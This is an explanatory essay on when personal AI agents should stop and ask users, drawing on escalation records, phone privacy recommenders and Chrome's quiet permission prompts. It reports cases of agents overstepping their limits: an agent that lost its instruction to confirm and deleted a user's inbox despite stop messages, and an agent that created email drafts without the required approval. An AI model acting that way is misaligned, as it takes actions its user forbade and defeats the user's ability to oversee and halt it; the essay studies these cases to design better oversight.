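# Learning when a personal AI agent should stop and ask from other users' interventions

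## What an escalation record shows and when an agent should ask

A personal agent is an AI system that takes actions for one person, such as sending mail, buying things or changing files. A stop-and-ask rule sets which actions the agent may take alone and which it must ask its user about first. A new user has given the agent almost no information to base this rule on. One proposal is for the agent's maker to log the times when earlier users refused, halted, reversed or corrected their agents, and to start each new user with a rule fitted to that log, called the escalation record.

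Suppose a mail agent has served its user for one day. The user asked for a tidier inbox, and the agent is about to delete 200 old messages. No earlier instruction covers old mail. The agents of a thousand earlier users reached the same point, and 30 of those users stopped the deletion. The pooled rate, the share of all recorded users who stopped this kind of action, is 3%. Whether 3% is a reason to ask depends on what a stop means and how bad a mistake would be.

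### Refusals, halts, reversals and corrections

In a refusal, the agent asks whether to do something, such as delete the 200 messages, and the user declines. This is the clearest signal in the record because the agent hasn't acted yet and the user has at least seen the question. But it doesn't show whether the user objects to deleting old mail in general, to deleting this batch, or to deciding just then. Refusals also exist only where a product already asks. If the maker lets agents delete without asking, the record will contain no refusals of deletion, however many users would have refused.

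A user halts an agent while its action is running. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it start deleting mail. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot showing a command to trash everything in the inbox that was older than 15 February and not on a keep list. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue reported that the agent had lost the instruction to confirm during context compaction, when an agent condenses its earlier conversation to save room. Yue's messages from a phone did not stop the agent, and Yue had to end the program at the computer running it.

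The reason for a halt is seldom plain. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of people working alongside browser agents, found that people stepped in when an agent clicked the wrong element or got stuck in a loop, and also when it broke a preference they had never stated, such as a brand of toothpaste. Only the unstated preference bears on permission. Someone who halts a clumsy deletion may have no objection to a competent one. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of people overseeing agents that operate a screen, participants often ended a task when the agent did something they didn't expect, so a halt can also reflect surprise.

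A reversal comes afterwards, when the user fetches the messages back from the trash. It shows that the user saw the result and did not want it. A permanent deletion can't be reversed, however, so the record has the fewest reversals for the actions that do the most lasting damage. Users can also reverse an action where the agent can't see it. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, users of Gemini Spark, Google's personal agent, undo its changes by following a link and editing the result in the mail or document service itself. To count those edits, a maker would have to join the agent's log to the other service's log.

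A correction in words ("keep anything from my landlord") is the only signal that comes with a reason. The agent still has to guess how broadly to apply it, because the user may mean this landlord or every letter about housing. Users also skip corrections when doing the work themselves is quicker. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise agents through 40 trials. In two trials, the participant found the error, downloaded the file and fixed it without telling the agent.

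A user's choice among these responses is also informative. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a paper on how robots can learn goals from human behaviour, uses the off switch as an example. A person who turns the robot off has also decided against correcting it, which suggests that stopping it altogether was the better remedy. By that reasoning, shutting down the mail agent and typing a line about the landlord should not count as equal stops.

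### What silence leaves open

The other 970 users in the example did nothing, and the log records them all the same way. Some agreed with the deletion, some never looked, and others have not yet found the damage. For example, a user may not miss a deleted receipt until their tax return is due.

Research on oversight suggests that people often don't check what an AI does. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found, in a formative study of 12 people's everyday AI use, that users are often unaware of their lapses in oversight, so asking them whether they had checked would not reliably show whether they had. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which analysed users' own accounts of delegation gone wrong, notes that interfaces now display raw traces of an agent's actions, but that this visibility does not by itself produce effective oversight. In the screen-agent study, eight participants described switching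 between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly.

Users can miss an error even when they check the agent's work. Zhou and colleagues report that participants failed to identify a mistake in 5 of their 40 trials. Two of those trials were hotel bookings in which it was debatable whether the agent's choice was wrong. In the other three, from the cooking game Overcooked, participants noticed an odd result but missed where it began because they expected the agent to correct itself.

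A user's failure to object to a small action is even weaker evidence about a large one. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue had first tried OpenClaw on a small "toy" inbox. A log of an uneventful trial would have given no warning of what the agent did with the full inbox.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the user would object to the action, L the loss if the agent takes an unwanted action, and c the cost of a prompt, which includes the interruption and the delay. All costs are in one unit, say minutes of the user's time. If the agent acts without asking, its expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user pays c every time and, so long as the user reads the prompt and answers correctly, avoids the loss. The agent should therefore ask when

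pL > c, or equivalently when p > c/L.

When p is 3%, whether the agent should ask depends on the ratio of L to c. Suppose a prompt takes 15 seconds of the user's time. If an unwanted deletion takes five minutes to fix, by moving messages back out of the trash, then L is 20 times c, pL is 0.6c, and the agent should go ahead. If it takes 25 minutes, because the user has to write to people for copies, then L is 100 times c, pL is 3c, and the agent should ask. The threshold of p above which the agent should ask is 5% in the first case and 1% in the second.

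How silence is interpreted can change whether the agent should ask. If only half of the thousand users looked, the 30 stops came from 500 people, a rate of 6%, which is high enough to justify a prompt even at the ratio of 20. The raw 3% could therefore be too low, but 6% could equally be too high, since people who keep watch may be the ones most inclined to object.

If users catch only a fraction r of the unwanted actions that prompts show them, the condition becomes rpL > c. At a ratio of 100, if users catch three in ten unwanted deletions, a prompt has an expected benefit of 0.9c and is no longer worth showing. Approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests unread after seeing many, lowers r.

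An escalation record provides evidence about p but very little about L. Suppose 30 users in a thousand stop their agents from archiving newsletters, and 30 in a thousand stop a permanent deletion. The pooled rates are identical, even though archiving can be undone with a click. L also differs from person to person. It has to be estimated instead from whether the action can be undone, how much it affects, and what users say matters to them. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* were willing to hand over procedural work but wanted to make important decisions themselves, typically those with real-world consequences, such as financial choices that are hard to reverse.

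The rule is a special case of an older one, used in LookOut, an assistant that Eric Horvitz built at Microsoft Research in the late 1990s. LookOut read incoming mail and offered to put meetings in the calendar. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes how the program estimates the probability that the user wants the service and compares the expected utility of acting, asking and doing nothing. This gives two thresholds for the probability. The program acts above the upper one, opens a dialog between the two, and leaves the user alone below the lower one. The condition pL > c marks the upper threshold when the burden of a prompt, c, is the same whatever the answer. The lower threshold matters for the mail agent too. If B is the benefit of a clean-up the user wants, asking beats doing nothing only when (1 − p)B > c, so an agent that is nearly certain of a refusal should not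 ask.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives an agent four options: stay silent, ask, assist (such as by offering a draft the user can reject) or act. It subtracts separate penalties for interruption, questioning, wrongful execution or rollback, and loss of privacy from the benefit of the task. It also treats a user's acceptance as an observation to interpret and warns against automatically maximising it, which is sensible because many apparent acceptances are only the user's silence.

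### Estimating p from other people's records

Collaborative filtering predicts a person's choices from those of people who made similar choices in the past. Many film and book recommendations use it. Here is a made-up record of four users and three actions, with the new user added at two points in the first day.

| User | Archive newsletters | Send a reply | Delete old mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | let through | stopped | stopped |
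| B | let through | let through | let through |
| C | let through | stopped | stopped |
| D | let through | let through | let through |
| New user, morning | let through | no record | ? |
| New user, evening | let through | stopped | ? |

Two of the four earlier users stopped the deletion, a pooled rate of 50%. By evening the new user has stopped a reply, as A and C did. A and C also stopped the deletion, so the prediction moves towards asking. Four rows are too few to prove anything, and every "let through" is uncertain because silence may not mean approval. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu et al., 2025) studied how people decide what data an agent may use, in order to automate those decisions.

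Preference learning fits a model of what people want to their recorded choices or comparisons. The model can use an action's properties, such as whether it is reversible, how many items it affects and whether a stranger will see the result, so it can score actions that no one in the record has encountered. A common version assumes that people choose the better option more reliably when more is at stake. If v is how much better halting is for the user than letting the agent continue, the chance of a halt is 1/(1 + e^(−βv)), where β measures how closely choices follow value. At βv = 0 the user halts the agent half the time, and at βv = 3 about 95% of the time. In principle, then, how often people halt the agent is some evidence of how much they mind what it does. But the formula applies only when the user is watching, and people who seldom watch may rarely halt the agent even if they would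 object strongly.

Cold start is the problem of predicting for a new user who has little or no record. The morning row of the table shows this problem, because everyone lets newsletters go to the archive. The new user therefore resembles A, B, C and D equally, and the best available guess is the pooled rate. Horvitz shipped LookOut with a model already trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and with default utilities that users could change. The program then kept learning from its user's behaviour. Partial pooling combines the population's record with the user's own, and gives the user's own more weight as it grows.

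The weight an agent initially gives to other users' data can determine whether it stops to ask. Suppose the agent treats the pooled 3% as 100 observations of this user, three of them stops. One refusal to delete old mail on the first day raises the estimate to 4 in 101, about 4%. If the agent treats the same 3% as only ten observations, one refusal raises it to 1.3 in 11, about 12%. With a threshold of 5%, the agent would keep deleting in the first case and start asking in the second. Zhou and colleagues propose this kind of updating for a different quantity, the chance that an agent performs a step correctly, and leave the right weight for the starting figure as an open problem.

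### How agent products set the rule now

Published product rules mostly sort actions by kind. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, would not permanently delete the 200 messages, because Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits permanent deletion, including of emails, regardless of what the user has allowed. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says that Cowork, a desktop agent, asks the user before permanently deleting any files, but this protection does not cover computer use, in which the agent clicks and types on the user's own screen. Google designed Gemini Spark to ask for confirmation before it sends communications, modifies data, makes purchases or submits web forms.

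In ChatGPT, whether the agent asks depends more on a setting. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. Its examples of actions that may need extra review include deleting a record, sending messages, and making purchases. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can also write confirmation policies for different levels of risk tolerance, according to *Introducing GPT-5.4*.

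Reversibility, money and exposure to outsiders are rough guides to L. The help pages give no figure for how often users object to an action, but escalation records could supply one.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the widest view of current practice, with a review of 21 proposed permission systems and trials of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. It distinguishes product-level rules, which are the same for everyone, from user-level rules. A product-level rule might block passport details from going to any site except a recognised airline's. That would be too strict for someone booking through a small travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number. Five of the 21 systems predict a policy from context without the user specifying anything, and Wu and colleagues' system predicts one from a limited set of users' past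 decisions. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tended either to prompt frequently or to rely on an AI reviewer that the user can barely see or control. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser (according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the company has since withdrawn that mode in favour of ChatGPT Work). In the Claude chatbot, with email drafts set to "Needs approval", the agent sometimes created a draft without asking, and the browser's log showed the request marked as needing no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. In Cowork, permission to delete files in a folder stayed with the old session, and the user could not withdraw it from within the app. Both behaviours would distort an escalation record, because users cannot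 refuse a request they never see, and one early "Allow" can authorise many later deletions that nobody considered.

### A timing rule built without records of stops

Zhou and colleagues decided when an agent should ask without using a record of other users' objections. They worked on multi-step tasks, where the agent usually finishes before the user inspects the result. Seven of the eight people in their formative study disliked that arrangement. When something was wrong, participants typically went back through the history to find the faulty step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

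The model puts a time on each of those stages. It then calculates an expected time for every possible pair of checkpoints. This is the time the user needs to confirm the work plus, for each step where the first error might be, the probability of that error multiplied by the time to find it, correct it and redo what followed. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to pick the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. The inputs are the agent's success rate at each step and average checking times from a pilot with ten people.

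In the main experiment, 48 participants supervised a simulated agent at shopping (8 steps), image editing (12 steps) and Overcooked (16 steps). The researchers planted errors in most trials and set the agent's accuracy per step between 87.5% and 93%, which gave it roughly a one-in-three chance of completing a task unaided. Average time per task fell from 264.70 seconds with a single check at the end to 228.86 seconds with intermediate checks, a saving of 13.54%. Intermediate checks saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. They would save less time with a more accurate agent. Of the participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

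This model measures only time, so L is the minutes spent on repair, and p is the chance that the agent has made a mistake. Neither accounts for the loss of the 200 messages. The agent may delete exactly the messages it meant to delete and the user may still object, and no amount of repair time can restore messages that are permanently gone. Zhou and colleagues name permanent deletion of a file as a harm that their model leaves out, and suggest that future work explore mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent appears to be.

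## Phone privacy settings recommended from other users' choices

Between 2012 and 2017, several research groups tried to spare phone users some privacy decisions by predicting whether they would let an app read the phone's location, contacts or messages. This question is narrower than any an agent faces, but a phone with dozens of apps raised it too often for most people to answer carefully each time. The researchers had a large record of other people's choices and a short record of the user's own, and a stop-and-ask rule could use the same two kinds of evidence.

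### A majority vote for each app

In *ProtectMyPrivacy*, Agarwal and Hall (2013) describe an iPhone tool of the same name that they released in February 2012. When an app first tried to read the phone's identifier, location, address book or music library, the tool paused the app and offered two buttons, Protect and Allow. Protect gave the app false data, such as an address book with scrambled names and numbers. The tool ran only on jailbroken phones, whose owners had removed Apple's limits on what software they could install.

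By December 2012 the tool had 90,621 users, who had made 5.97 million decisions. Those who shared their decisions received recommendations for their other apps in return. A server calculated the share of users who had chosen Protect for each app and each kind of data. It recommended Protect if the share was 55% or more, Allow if it was 45% or less, and nothing in between. A decision counted only if the person had used the app for more than a week and had made decisions about more than ten other apps. Agarwal and Hall added these conditions to keep developers from manipulating the recommendations and to leave out people who had barely used the tool.

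The vote produced recommendations for 97.1% of the 10,000 most popular apps and for 69.6% of all apps with at least five users. People accepted 67.1% of the 1.94 million recommendations they saw.

A cut-off near one half treats the two mistakes as equally bad. That was tolerable for a tool that only made suggestions, but an agent's maker could not safely copy that cut-off. In the earlier mail example, 3% of users stopped the deletion, so this rule would favour deleting the messages even if no one could recover them. Under the condition p > c/L, a cut-off of 45% suits an unwanted action that is only about 2.2 times as bad as a prompt. Google's Chrome browser later also used pooled refusals, to make some websites' permission requests less intrusive.

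Agarwal and Hall also found that they could recommend settings for as many apps using only experts' decisions as they could using everyone's. They classed 1,133 people, about 1% of users, as experts because each had made at least 364 decisions across at least 163 apps. This is encouraging for an agent maker with few active users, but the experts were chosen only for how often they made decisions. When asked to rate their own knowledge of the iPhone's software, 33% of the experts who replied rated it high or very high, compared with 25% of the others. A small group of frequent users could therefore set the starting rule for everyone without knowing much more than the rest.

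### One default or a few profiles

A vote gives everyone with the same app the same advice. Agarwal and Hall suggested sorting users by how much they cared about privacy, but did not know whether people would accept the resulting advice more often. *Reconciling Mobile App Privacy and Usability on Smartphones* (Liu, Lin and Sadeh, 2013) examined how well one default could suit different users. It used ten days of settings from 4.8 million users of LBE Privacy Guard, an app for rooted Android phones (the Android counterpart of jailbroken ones). Most of these users were in mainland China. For each app, they could set each of 12 permissions to allow, deny or ask every time.

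Most users had left the settings alone, and only about 3% changed anything during the ten days. The researchers kept 239,402 people, 5% of the total, who had at least 20 apps and had chosen "deny" or "ask" by hand at least once. This avoids treating unchanged settings as approval, but it also excludes anyone who read the settings and was happy to allow everything, so the remaining data skews towards people who refuse.

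A single default would have worked for these users on some settings but failed on many others. For the 100 most popular apps, at least 80% of users made the same choice on 63.9% of app-permission combinations. Across all combinations with at least five users, the share was only 51.4%. For the remaining combinations, any default would have gone against the choices of more than a fifth of the users it applied to.

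The researchers then used an algorithm to group users with similar preferences. They described each person by 12 numbers, one per permission, running from −1 for someone who always denied it to +1 for someone who always allowed it. One group denied most permissions whether the researchers asked for three groups or six. With six, two of the groups differed sharply over location. The average variance in people's choices fell from 0.511 across all users to 0.216 within five groups. Three groups predicted settings nearly as well as a larger number did and were more stable, with fewer people changing groups when the researchers repeated the clustering on nine-tenths of the users.

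A model that also used a new user's own choices for a fifth of their apps predicted their remaining choices with 87.8% accuracy. When it asked the user about the 10% of decisions it was least sure of, overall accuracy rose to 91.8%, but that figure counts every decision the user made as correct. On the 90% of decisions it made without asking (its coverage), the model was right about 90.9% of the time.

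### An assistant that asks a few questions

A group at Carnegie Mellon University, including two of the LBE researchers, next built an assistant that real users could try. *To Deny, or Not to Deny* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016), a draft of the work, explains how they made the assistant's profiles. They gave 84 users of rooted Android phones a permission manager and, for a week, sent each user a daily message about what their apps had been reading and how often. The messages were meant to make users think carefully about their final settings.

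The researchers derived seven profiles from those settings. One permissive profile covered 67 of the 84 people, another covered two people who denied most requests, and the other five covered the remaining 15. To check whether 84 people were enough, the researchers drew samples of different sizes from a survey of 725 people and found that accuracy improved only slightly once samples exceeded 80 to 100 people. But most people in the field study were permissive, so average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a profile built from two people fits the next person assigned to it.

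The assistant asked a new user at most five yes-or-no questions, chosen according to the apps on the phone. For example, it might ask about apps that used location for advertising. It used the answers to assign the user to a profile, then listed permissions to deny, with a switch beside each. It recommended only denials because Android allowed everything by default. In the draft's trial, 13 of the 29 people who used the assistant received no recommendations.

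*Follow My Recommendations*, by Liu, Andersen and colleagues, presented the final results in June 2016. The trial had 72 participants. According to *It's Automatic* (Spice, 2016), the university's account of the study, 49 of them used the assistant and 23 did not. Participants adopted 78.7% of the recommendations and later changed 5.1% of the settings they had adopted. Spice adds that people with the assistant ended the study more comfortable with their settings than people without it.

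Researchers have since applied collaborative filtering to privacy rules for smart speakers, which govern what data a speaker may share and with whom. Alt and Mühlhäuser applied privacy profiles to connected devices in other people's homes, and compared assistants with different degrees of autonomy in a study of 1,126 participants.

### What an accepted recommendation shows

Acceptance rates of 67.1% and 78.7% are limited evidence that the recommendations suited people, because people tend to accept what a system proposes. Someone may accept a recommendation because it matches a view they already hold, because they trust whoever made it, or because they have no view and want to get on with using the phone. In the draft's trial, seven people accepted everything the assistant recommended. Five of them said the recommendations matched their preferences, and five said they trusted the assistant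 (they could give more than one reason).

Agarwal and Hall found that after recommendations appeared, the share of users protecting their data rose for most apps where the tool recommended Protect and fell where it recommended Allow. They took this as a sign that the feature worked. The shift does show that the recommendations influenced users, but it doesn't show that the advice was good, since users following bad advice would produce the same pattern.

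They also ran a comparison that could have shown whether the advice was good or merely persuasive. For a week in December 2012, half the users of a new version saw recommendations based on everyone's decisions, and the other half saw the experts' recommendations. For access to the phone's identifier, the two sets matched on only 74.2% of apps, yet people accepted 75% of the general recommendations and 73.8% of the expert ones. Each set may have been right about half of the disputed apps, or people may have accepted whichever recommendation they saw. The acceptance rates alone don't show which explanation is correct.

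The low rate of later changes in the Carnegie Mellon trial is better evidence, since participants had time to live with their settings and daily reminders to review them. But the reminders showed people what their apps had been reading, which is a reason to deny more. To learn that a denial had been needless, users would have had to notice a missing feature and trace it to the setting. The draft describes only six days of reminders, and a feature used once a month might not come up in that time. Starting settings can also shape what people later want. Liu and colleagues cite a three-week trial by Wilson and others in which people's starting profile seemed to have a lasting effect on the location-sharing settings they chose.

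If a maker feeds accepted recommendations back into the record, a narrow majority can grow without anyone's preferences changing. Suppose 1,000 people decide unaided and 550 choose Protect. The next 1,000 see a recommendation to protect, and 670 accept it. The pooled rate is now 61%, though the second group might have split 55 to 45 without the recommendation. ProtectMyPrivacy logged whether each decision followed a recommendation, which would let a maker exclude the ones that did. An agent's maker would need to log the same detail for escalations. It would also need to ask some users without suggesting an answer, so that it could compare the rule with their choices.

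### Predictions checked against people's own answers

Two studies from 2017 avoided this problem by asking people what they wanted before showing them any prediction. Both relied mainly on the user's own past decisions.

In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues studied 131 Android users for an average of 32 days. About once a day, each participant saw a data request an app had just made and said whether they would have allowed it. Participants wanted to refuse 60% of the 4,224 requests they saw. Their answers had no effect on the phone, so refusing could not stop an app from working, and people might refuse less often if it could.

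The researchers trained a model on 130 people's answers and tested it on the person left out, repeating this for every participant. With no answers from the new user, its median accuracy was 66.6%. Just over half the participants gave the same answer almost every time, and for them accuracy was 86.4%. For the others, whose answers varied with circumstances such as whether the app was visible, it was 56.2%, little better than chance. Android at the time asked once for each app and permission, then reused that answer. The researchers estimated that this approach was 84.6% accurate and required about 12 prompts per person over the study.

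Other users' choices alone therefore predicted less accurately than asking the user. Adding 12 of the new user's own answers raised the model's accuracy to 96.8%. The model still used everyone's data, but it relied heavily on how often this user had refused the same kind of request. Some of the gain came from repetition, because participants could see the same combination of app, permission and visibility up to three times. A mail agent about to delete old messages for the first time would have no earlier answer from its user to rely on.

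Wijesekera and colleagues criticise the LBE study for relying on people who had chosen to install a privacy tool, and for leaving out cases where someone denied a permission and later allowed it. They also calculate that asking users about 10% of decisions would mean a prompt every three minutes, whereas the LBE researchers had estimated about five questions in total. The figures differ because the LBE researchers counted settings, each of which covers every later use of a permission, while Wijesekera and colleagues counted each time an app tried to access data. An agent's maker faces the same choice, since a short questionnaire could cover a tenth of the kinds of action, but asking about a tenth of all individual actions would constantly interrupt the user.

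In *SmarPer*, Olejnik, Dacosta and colleagues recorded 8,521 decisions by 41 people, and the decisions actually took effect. Participants could allow a request, deny it or give the app less precise data, such as an approximate location. A separate model for each person predicted about 80% of the decisions correctly, compared with about 70% for always repeating the person's most common past answer. The fixed settings that participants chose at the end of the study matched only 61% of their earlier decisions. Single models trained on everyone's decisions made more errors than most of the individual models. That result is evidence against using one rule for everyone, but it doesn't test partial pooling.

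A system can predict users' choices accurately and still not do what they want. SmarPer was designed to imitate its users, and Olejnik and colleagues acknowledge that it will repeat their poor privacy decisions. Their participants reported more concern about apps reading their contacts than their location, but allowed 65% of requests for contacts and 25% of requests for location. A perfect predictor would reproduce that pattern, whether or not it was what they wanted. Similarly, a mail agent that learned from a user who approves every deletion without reading the email would predict the next approval well, but could delete a letter from the landlord that the user needed.

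## How Chrome quiets permission requests that most people refuse

Since 2020, Google's Chrome browser has used other people's refusals to set a default, for far more users than any of the phone tools reached. Websites need a user's permission to send notifications or read the user's location. Chrome normally shows a full prompt, a box with buttons to allow or block the request. When it predicts a refusal, it instead shows a quiet prompt, a small label in the address bar reading "Notifications blocked". The site then gets no permission unless the user clicks the label and allows the request.

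Few people want the notifications that sites offer. In *Shhh...be quiet!* (2021), Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues analysed how more than 300 million Chrome users responded to notification prompts over ten days in March 2020. Users allowed 10% of the requests on desktop and 21% on Android phones.

How often people refused requests outright also seemed to depend on how the prompt worked. Desktop users could leave the box open and carry on reading, but Android users had to deal with it before they could use the page. The average Android user blocked 54% of requests and ignored 3%, while the average desktop user blocked 15% and ignored 36%. Bilogrevic and colleagues believe the prompt had a significant influence, though they could not separate it from other differences between phones and computers. An agent's maker could have the same difficulty. If one version of a mail agent stops work until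 the user answers and another asks in a side panel, users will probably refuse the same deletion at different rates.

### The order in which Chrome decides

By 2023 Chrome chose its prompt for notification and location requests in a fixed order, which Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues set out in *Don't Interrupt Me* (2024):

1. If the site is among the 5% with the lowest grant rates for that permission, Chrome shows the "quietest" prompt, an icon with no words.
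2. Otherwise, if the user has chosen quieter messaging in the settings, Chrome shows the quiet prompt.
3. Otherwise, if the user has seen at least four full prompts in the last 28 days and a model predicts that they are very unlikely to allow this request, Chrome shows the quiet prompt.
4. Otherwise, Chrome shows the full prompt.

The first step applies a pooled rate to everyone, including new users with no record. In the 2021 version, a site could join the list only if Chrome had recorded at least 1,000 of its notification prompts in 28 days. More than 49% of the users who clicked Allow or Block had to choose Block, and that share had to stay among the highest 5% of all sites over repeated calculations. Ignored prompts did not count, because the researchers wanted the most explicit evidence that people objected. The resulting list had about 500 sites for desktop and 2,000 for Android, which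 accounted for 3% of all notification prompts on desktop and 1% on Android.

According to the Chromium Blog, Chrome would also remove a site from the list once more people accepted its requests. Escalation records need a similar way to expire. If a maker improves how its agent selects old mail for deletion, refusals of the earlier version's selections are poor evidence about the new version.

The model in the third step is a neural network that Google trains on data from users who have agreed to share usage reports and the addresses of pages they visit. Its inputs are the kind of permission, whether the device is a computer or a phone, whether the user clicked or typed in the five seconds before the request, and how many full prompts the user has seen in the past 28 days. The remaining inputs are the shares of those prompts that the user allowed, blocked, closed and ignored, calculated once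 for all permissions and once for the kind now requested.

None of these inputs identifies the website. The model learns from other people's records how well a history of refusals predicts the next refusal, then applies that to the user's own history. This step therefore does not help with cold start. Someone who has seen fewer than four full prompts in 28 days gets another full prompt, unless the site is on the list or the user has chosen quieter messaging. Harbach and colleagues added the four-prompt minimum so that Chrome would quiet prompts only for people who see more than one a week on average.

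They also set the model a precision target of at least 95%, meaning that users would have allowed at most one in 20 of the requests it quiets. They chose this target to protect websites, so that a site would lose no more than about 5% of its permissions to quieting.

### The 2021 experiment and the 2023 figures

Bilogrevic and colleagues had tested an earlier version of these steps that, instead of using the model, quieted all notification requests for anyone who had blocked three in a row within 28 days. More than 40 million people took part, half with quiet prompts available and half without. Those with quiet prompts available took up to 30% fewer unnecessary actions, such as clicking Block, and the researchers reported that grant rates dropped by less than 5%. The drop looks larger when averaged over websites instead of users. On Android, the average site's grant rate fell from 29.8% to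 27.1%, a relative drop of about 9%.

The earlier version rarely took effect, since the three-refusals rule applied to only 14% of desktop users. The model covered many more requests. Harbach and colleagues examined over 20 million desktop prompts from June 2023. The model evaluated 43% of the notification requests and quieted 96% of those, or about 41% of all notification requests. It evaluated 24% of the location requests and quieted 81% of those, or about 19% of the total. Users later allowed only about 1% of the quieted requests, which Harbach and colleagues report as 99% precision after the fact.

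### How an ignored prompt becomes agreement

That 99% counts every quiet prompt the user ignored as a correct prediction. But Google designed the quiet prompt to be easy to ignore, and users ignored it 99% of the time.

In September 2019, Bilogrevic and colleagues showed quiet prompts to random samples of people using a beta version of Chrome and compared their responses with those of a group who saw full prompts. Grant rates were 79% to 98% lower with the quiet prompts, depending on the design. Because the prompts were assigned at random, the groups should have wanted notifications equally often, so most people who would have clicked Allow on a full prompt evidently did not do so on a quiet one.

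An effect that large can make a poor predictor look accurate. Suppose a browser quieted desktop notification requests at random, and about 10% of users would have allowed the full prompt. If the quiet design puts off 79% of those users, as the best desktop design did in the beta test, only about 2% of all users will still allow the request, and the browser will score 98%. The exact figure would differ today because Google has since redesigned and moved the prompt. Even so, a score of 99% is weak evidence that the model picks the right requests. Harbach and colleagues also report that the model caught 96% of the notification requests that users did not grant, but a model that quiets 96% of all the requests it considers will catch about 96% of those whichever requests it picks. The 95% target is more informative, because the researchers tuned the model to meet it on full prompts.

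Harbach and colleagues also asked people who had just received a quiet prompt how likely they were to allow the site's request. Of those who answered, 25% said very or extremely likely, and 61% said less than moderately likely. The researchers suggest that the difference between this 25% and the 1% who actually allowed requests may reflect a familiar gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. That probably explains part of the difference, but 51% of respondents had not noticed the quiet prompt before the survey mentioned it, and many didn't know how to override it, so others may have wanted to allow the request and failed to do so. The real share of wrongly quieted requests is probably between 1% and 25%.

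If Chrome treated these ignored prompts as refusals when it trained the model, the error would grow. A user who blocked the first few full prompts would start to get quiet ones, overlook them, and so add more refusals to their record. The model's predicted chance of refusal would rise, and the user might never see a full prompt again, even if their preferences had changed. Harbach and colleagues describe how Chrome avoids this risk.

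### Showing some full prompts at random

Chrome trains the model only on responses to full prompts. To keep collecting these responses, it ignores the model's output for a random share of requests and shows the full prompt. Even if the model flagged every request for quieting, users would see full prompts for 15% to 30% of them.

Chrome shows some requests in full at random to measure how often users would allow them if they weren't quieted. In a made-up example, the model selects 1,000 requests to quiet. Chrome quiets 700 and shows the other 300, chosen at random, in full. Users allow 7 of the quiet requests (1%) and 24 of the full ones (8%). Without the full prompts, Google would have only the 1% figure. Because Chrome chose the 300 at random, 8% is the better estimate of how many people in either group would allow a full prompt. That is above the 5% limit, so the model is quieting too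 many requests.

Listed websites get similar treatment. In the 2021 version, 30% of users still saw the full prompt on a listed site, which let a site show that it had improved. The 28-day window also helps individual users, because Chrome stops consulting the model for them once enough old full prompts drop out of the window to bring the count below four.

Microsoft had no such check when it made quiet prompts the default for every site in its Edge browser in July 2020. Microsoft (2020) attributed the decision to the volume of complaints about unwanted notifications. Microsoft (2021) reported that those complaints largely stopped, but that fewer people accepted notifications from popular sites where acceptance had been high. Some users could not work out how to turn on notifications for their favourite sites. If Microsoft had only had a log that began with the quiet prompts, it might have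 concluded that people did not want notifications from these sites. It could see the problem because it had acceptance rates from before the change and because users complained.

Edge then switched to scoring each site from users' choices. Blocking a request counts strongly against the site, while ignoring or closing it counts weakly. Chrome's original site list did not count ignored requests. Sites with bad scores get quiet prompts, but Edge shows the full prompt at random on those sites to keep measuring whether people want it.

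An agent's maker could do the same by having the agent occasionally ask about an action that the learned rule would allow. If the rule lets a mail agent archive newsletters without asking, the agent could still ask one user in a hundred first. Those users' answers would show whether the other 99 stayed silent because they approved. The extra question takes the selected users a few seconds and can't itself cause an unwanted action.

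### What users thought of quieting

The question about allowing requests came from two surveys that Harbach and colleagues ran in Chrome in March 2023. The surveys appeared while a quiet prompt was on screen. The researchers kept 13,109 responses, in seven languages, from people in 156 countries. Only 1.3% of those invited agreed to take part, so the respondents may not be typical of Chrome's users.

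Of the 6,538 people who took the first survey, 84% found quieting at least moderately helpful. This shows approval of the feature more than of its accuracy, because people can like fewer interruptions and still want a notification Chrome just blocked. About 24% felt at least moderately uneasy, including 10% who were very or extremely uneasy. Among those who explained why, the most common complaint was a lack of control. Some wanted Chrome to ask first or make a recommendation instead.

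The second survey, of 6,571 people, suggests that the complaint had some basis. Only 40% chose a useful first step for overriding the quiet prompt, such as clicking on it, and 32% said they didn't know what to do. Harbach and colleagues estimate that 32% of people who saw the ordinary quiet prompt, and 18% of those who saw the quietest one, might want to allow the request but struggle to do so.

Unease varied widely by language. Among people answering in Japanese, 56% felt at least moderate unease, compared with 33% in Portuguese, 13% in Russian and 2% in Chinese (though only 90 people took the first survey in Chinese). Part of the variation comes from which prompt people had seen. About 70% of the Japanese respondents had seen the ordinary quiet prompt for notifications, which caused the most unease overall, while more than half of the Russian respondents had seen the quietest prompt, which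 caused the least. This can't explain all of the Japanese figure, because the average for the ordinary notification prompt was only 30%. A maker that looked only at the overall average would have missed how many Japanese users were uncomfortable.

People were also less uneasy when the survey attributed the decision to other users. When Chrome had quieted a notification request "based on your past choices", 30% felt at least moderately uneasy. For sites on the list, where the survey's explanation was that most people block the request or that the site's notifications may be disruptive, 18% did.

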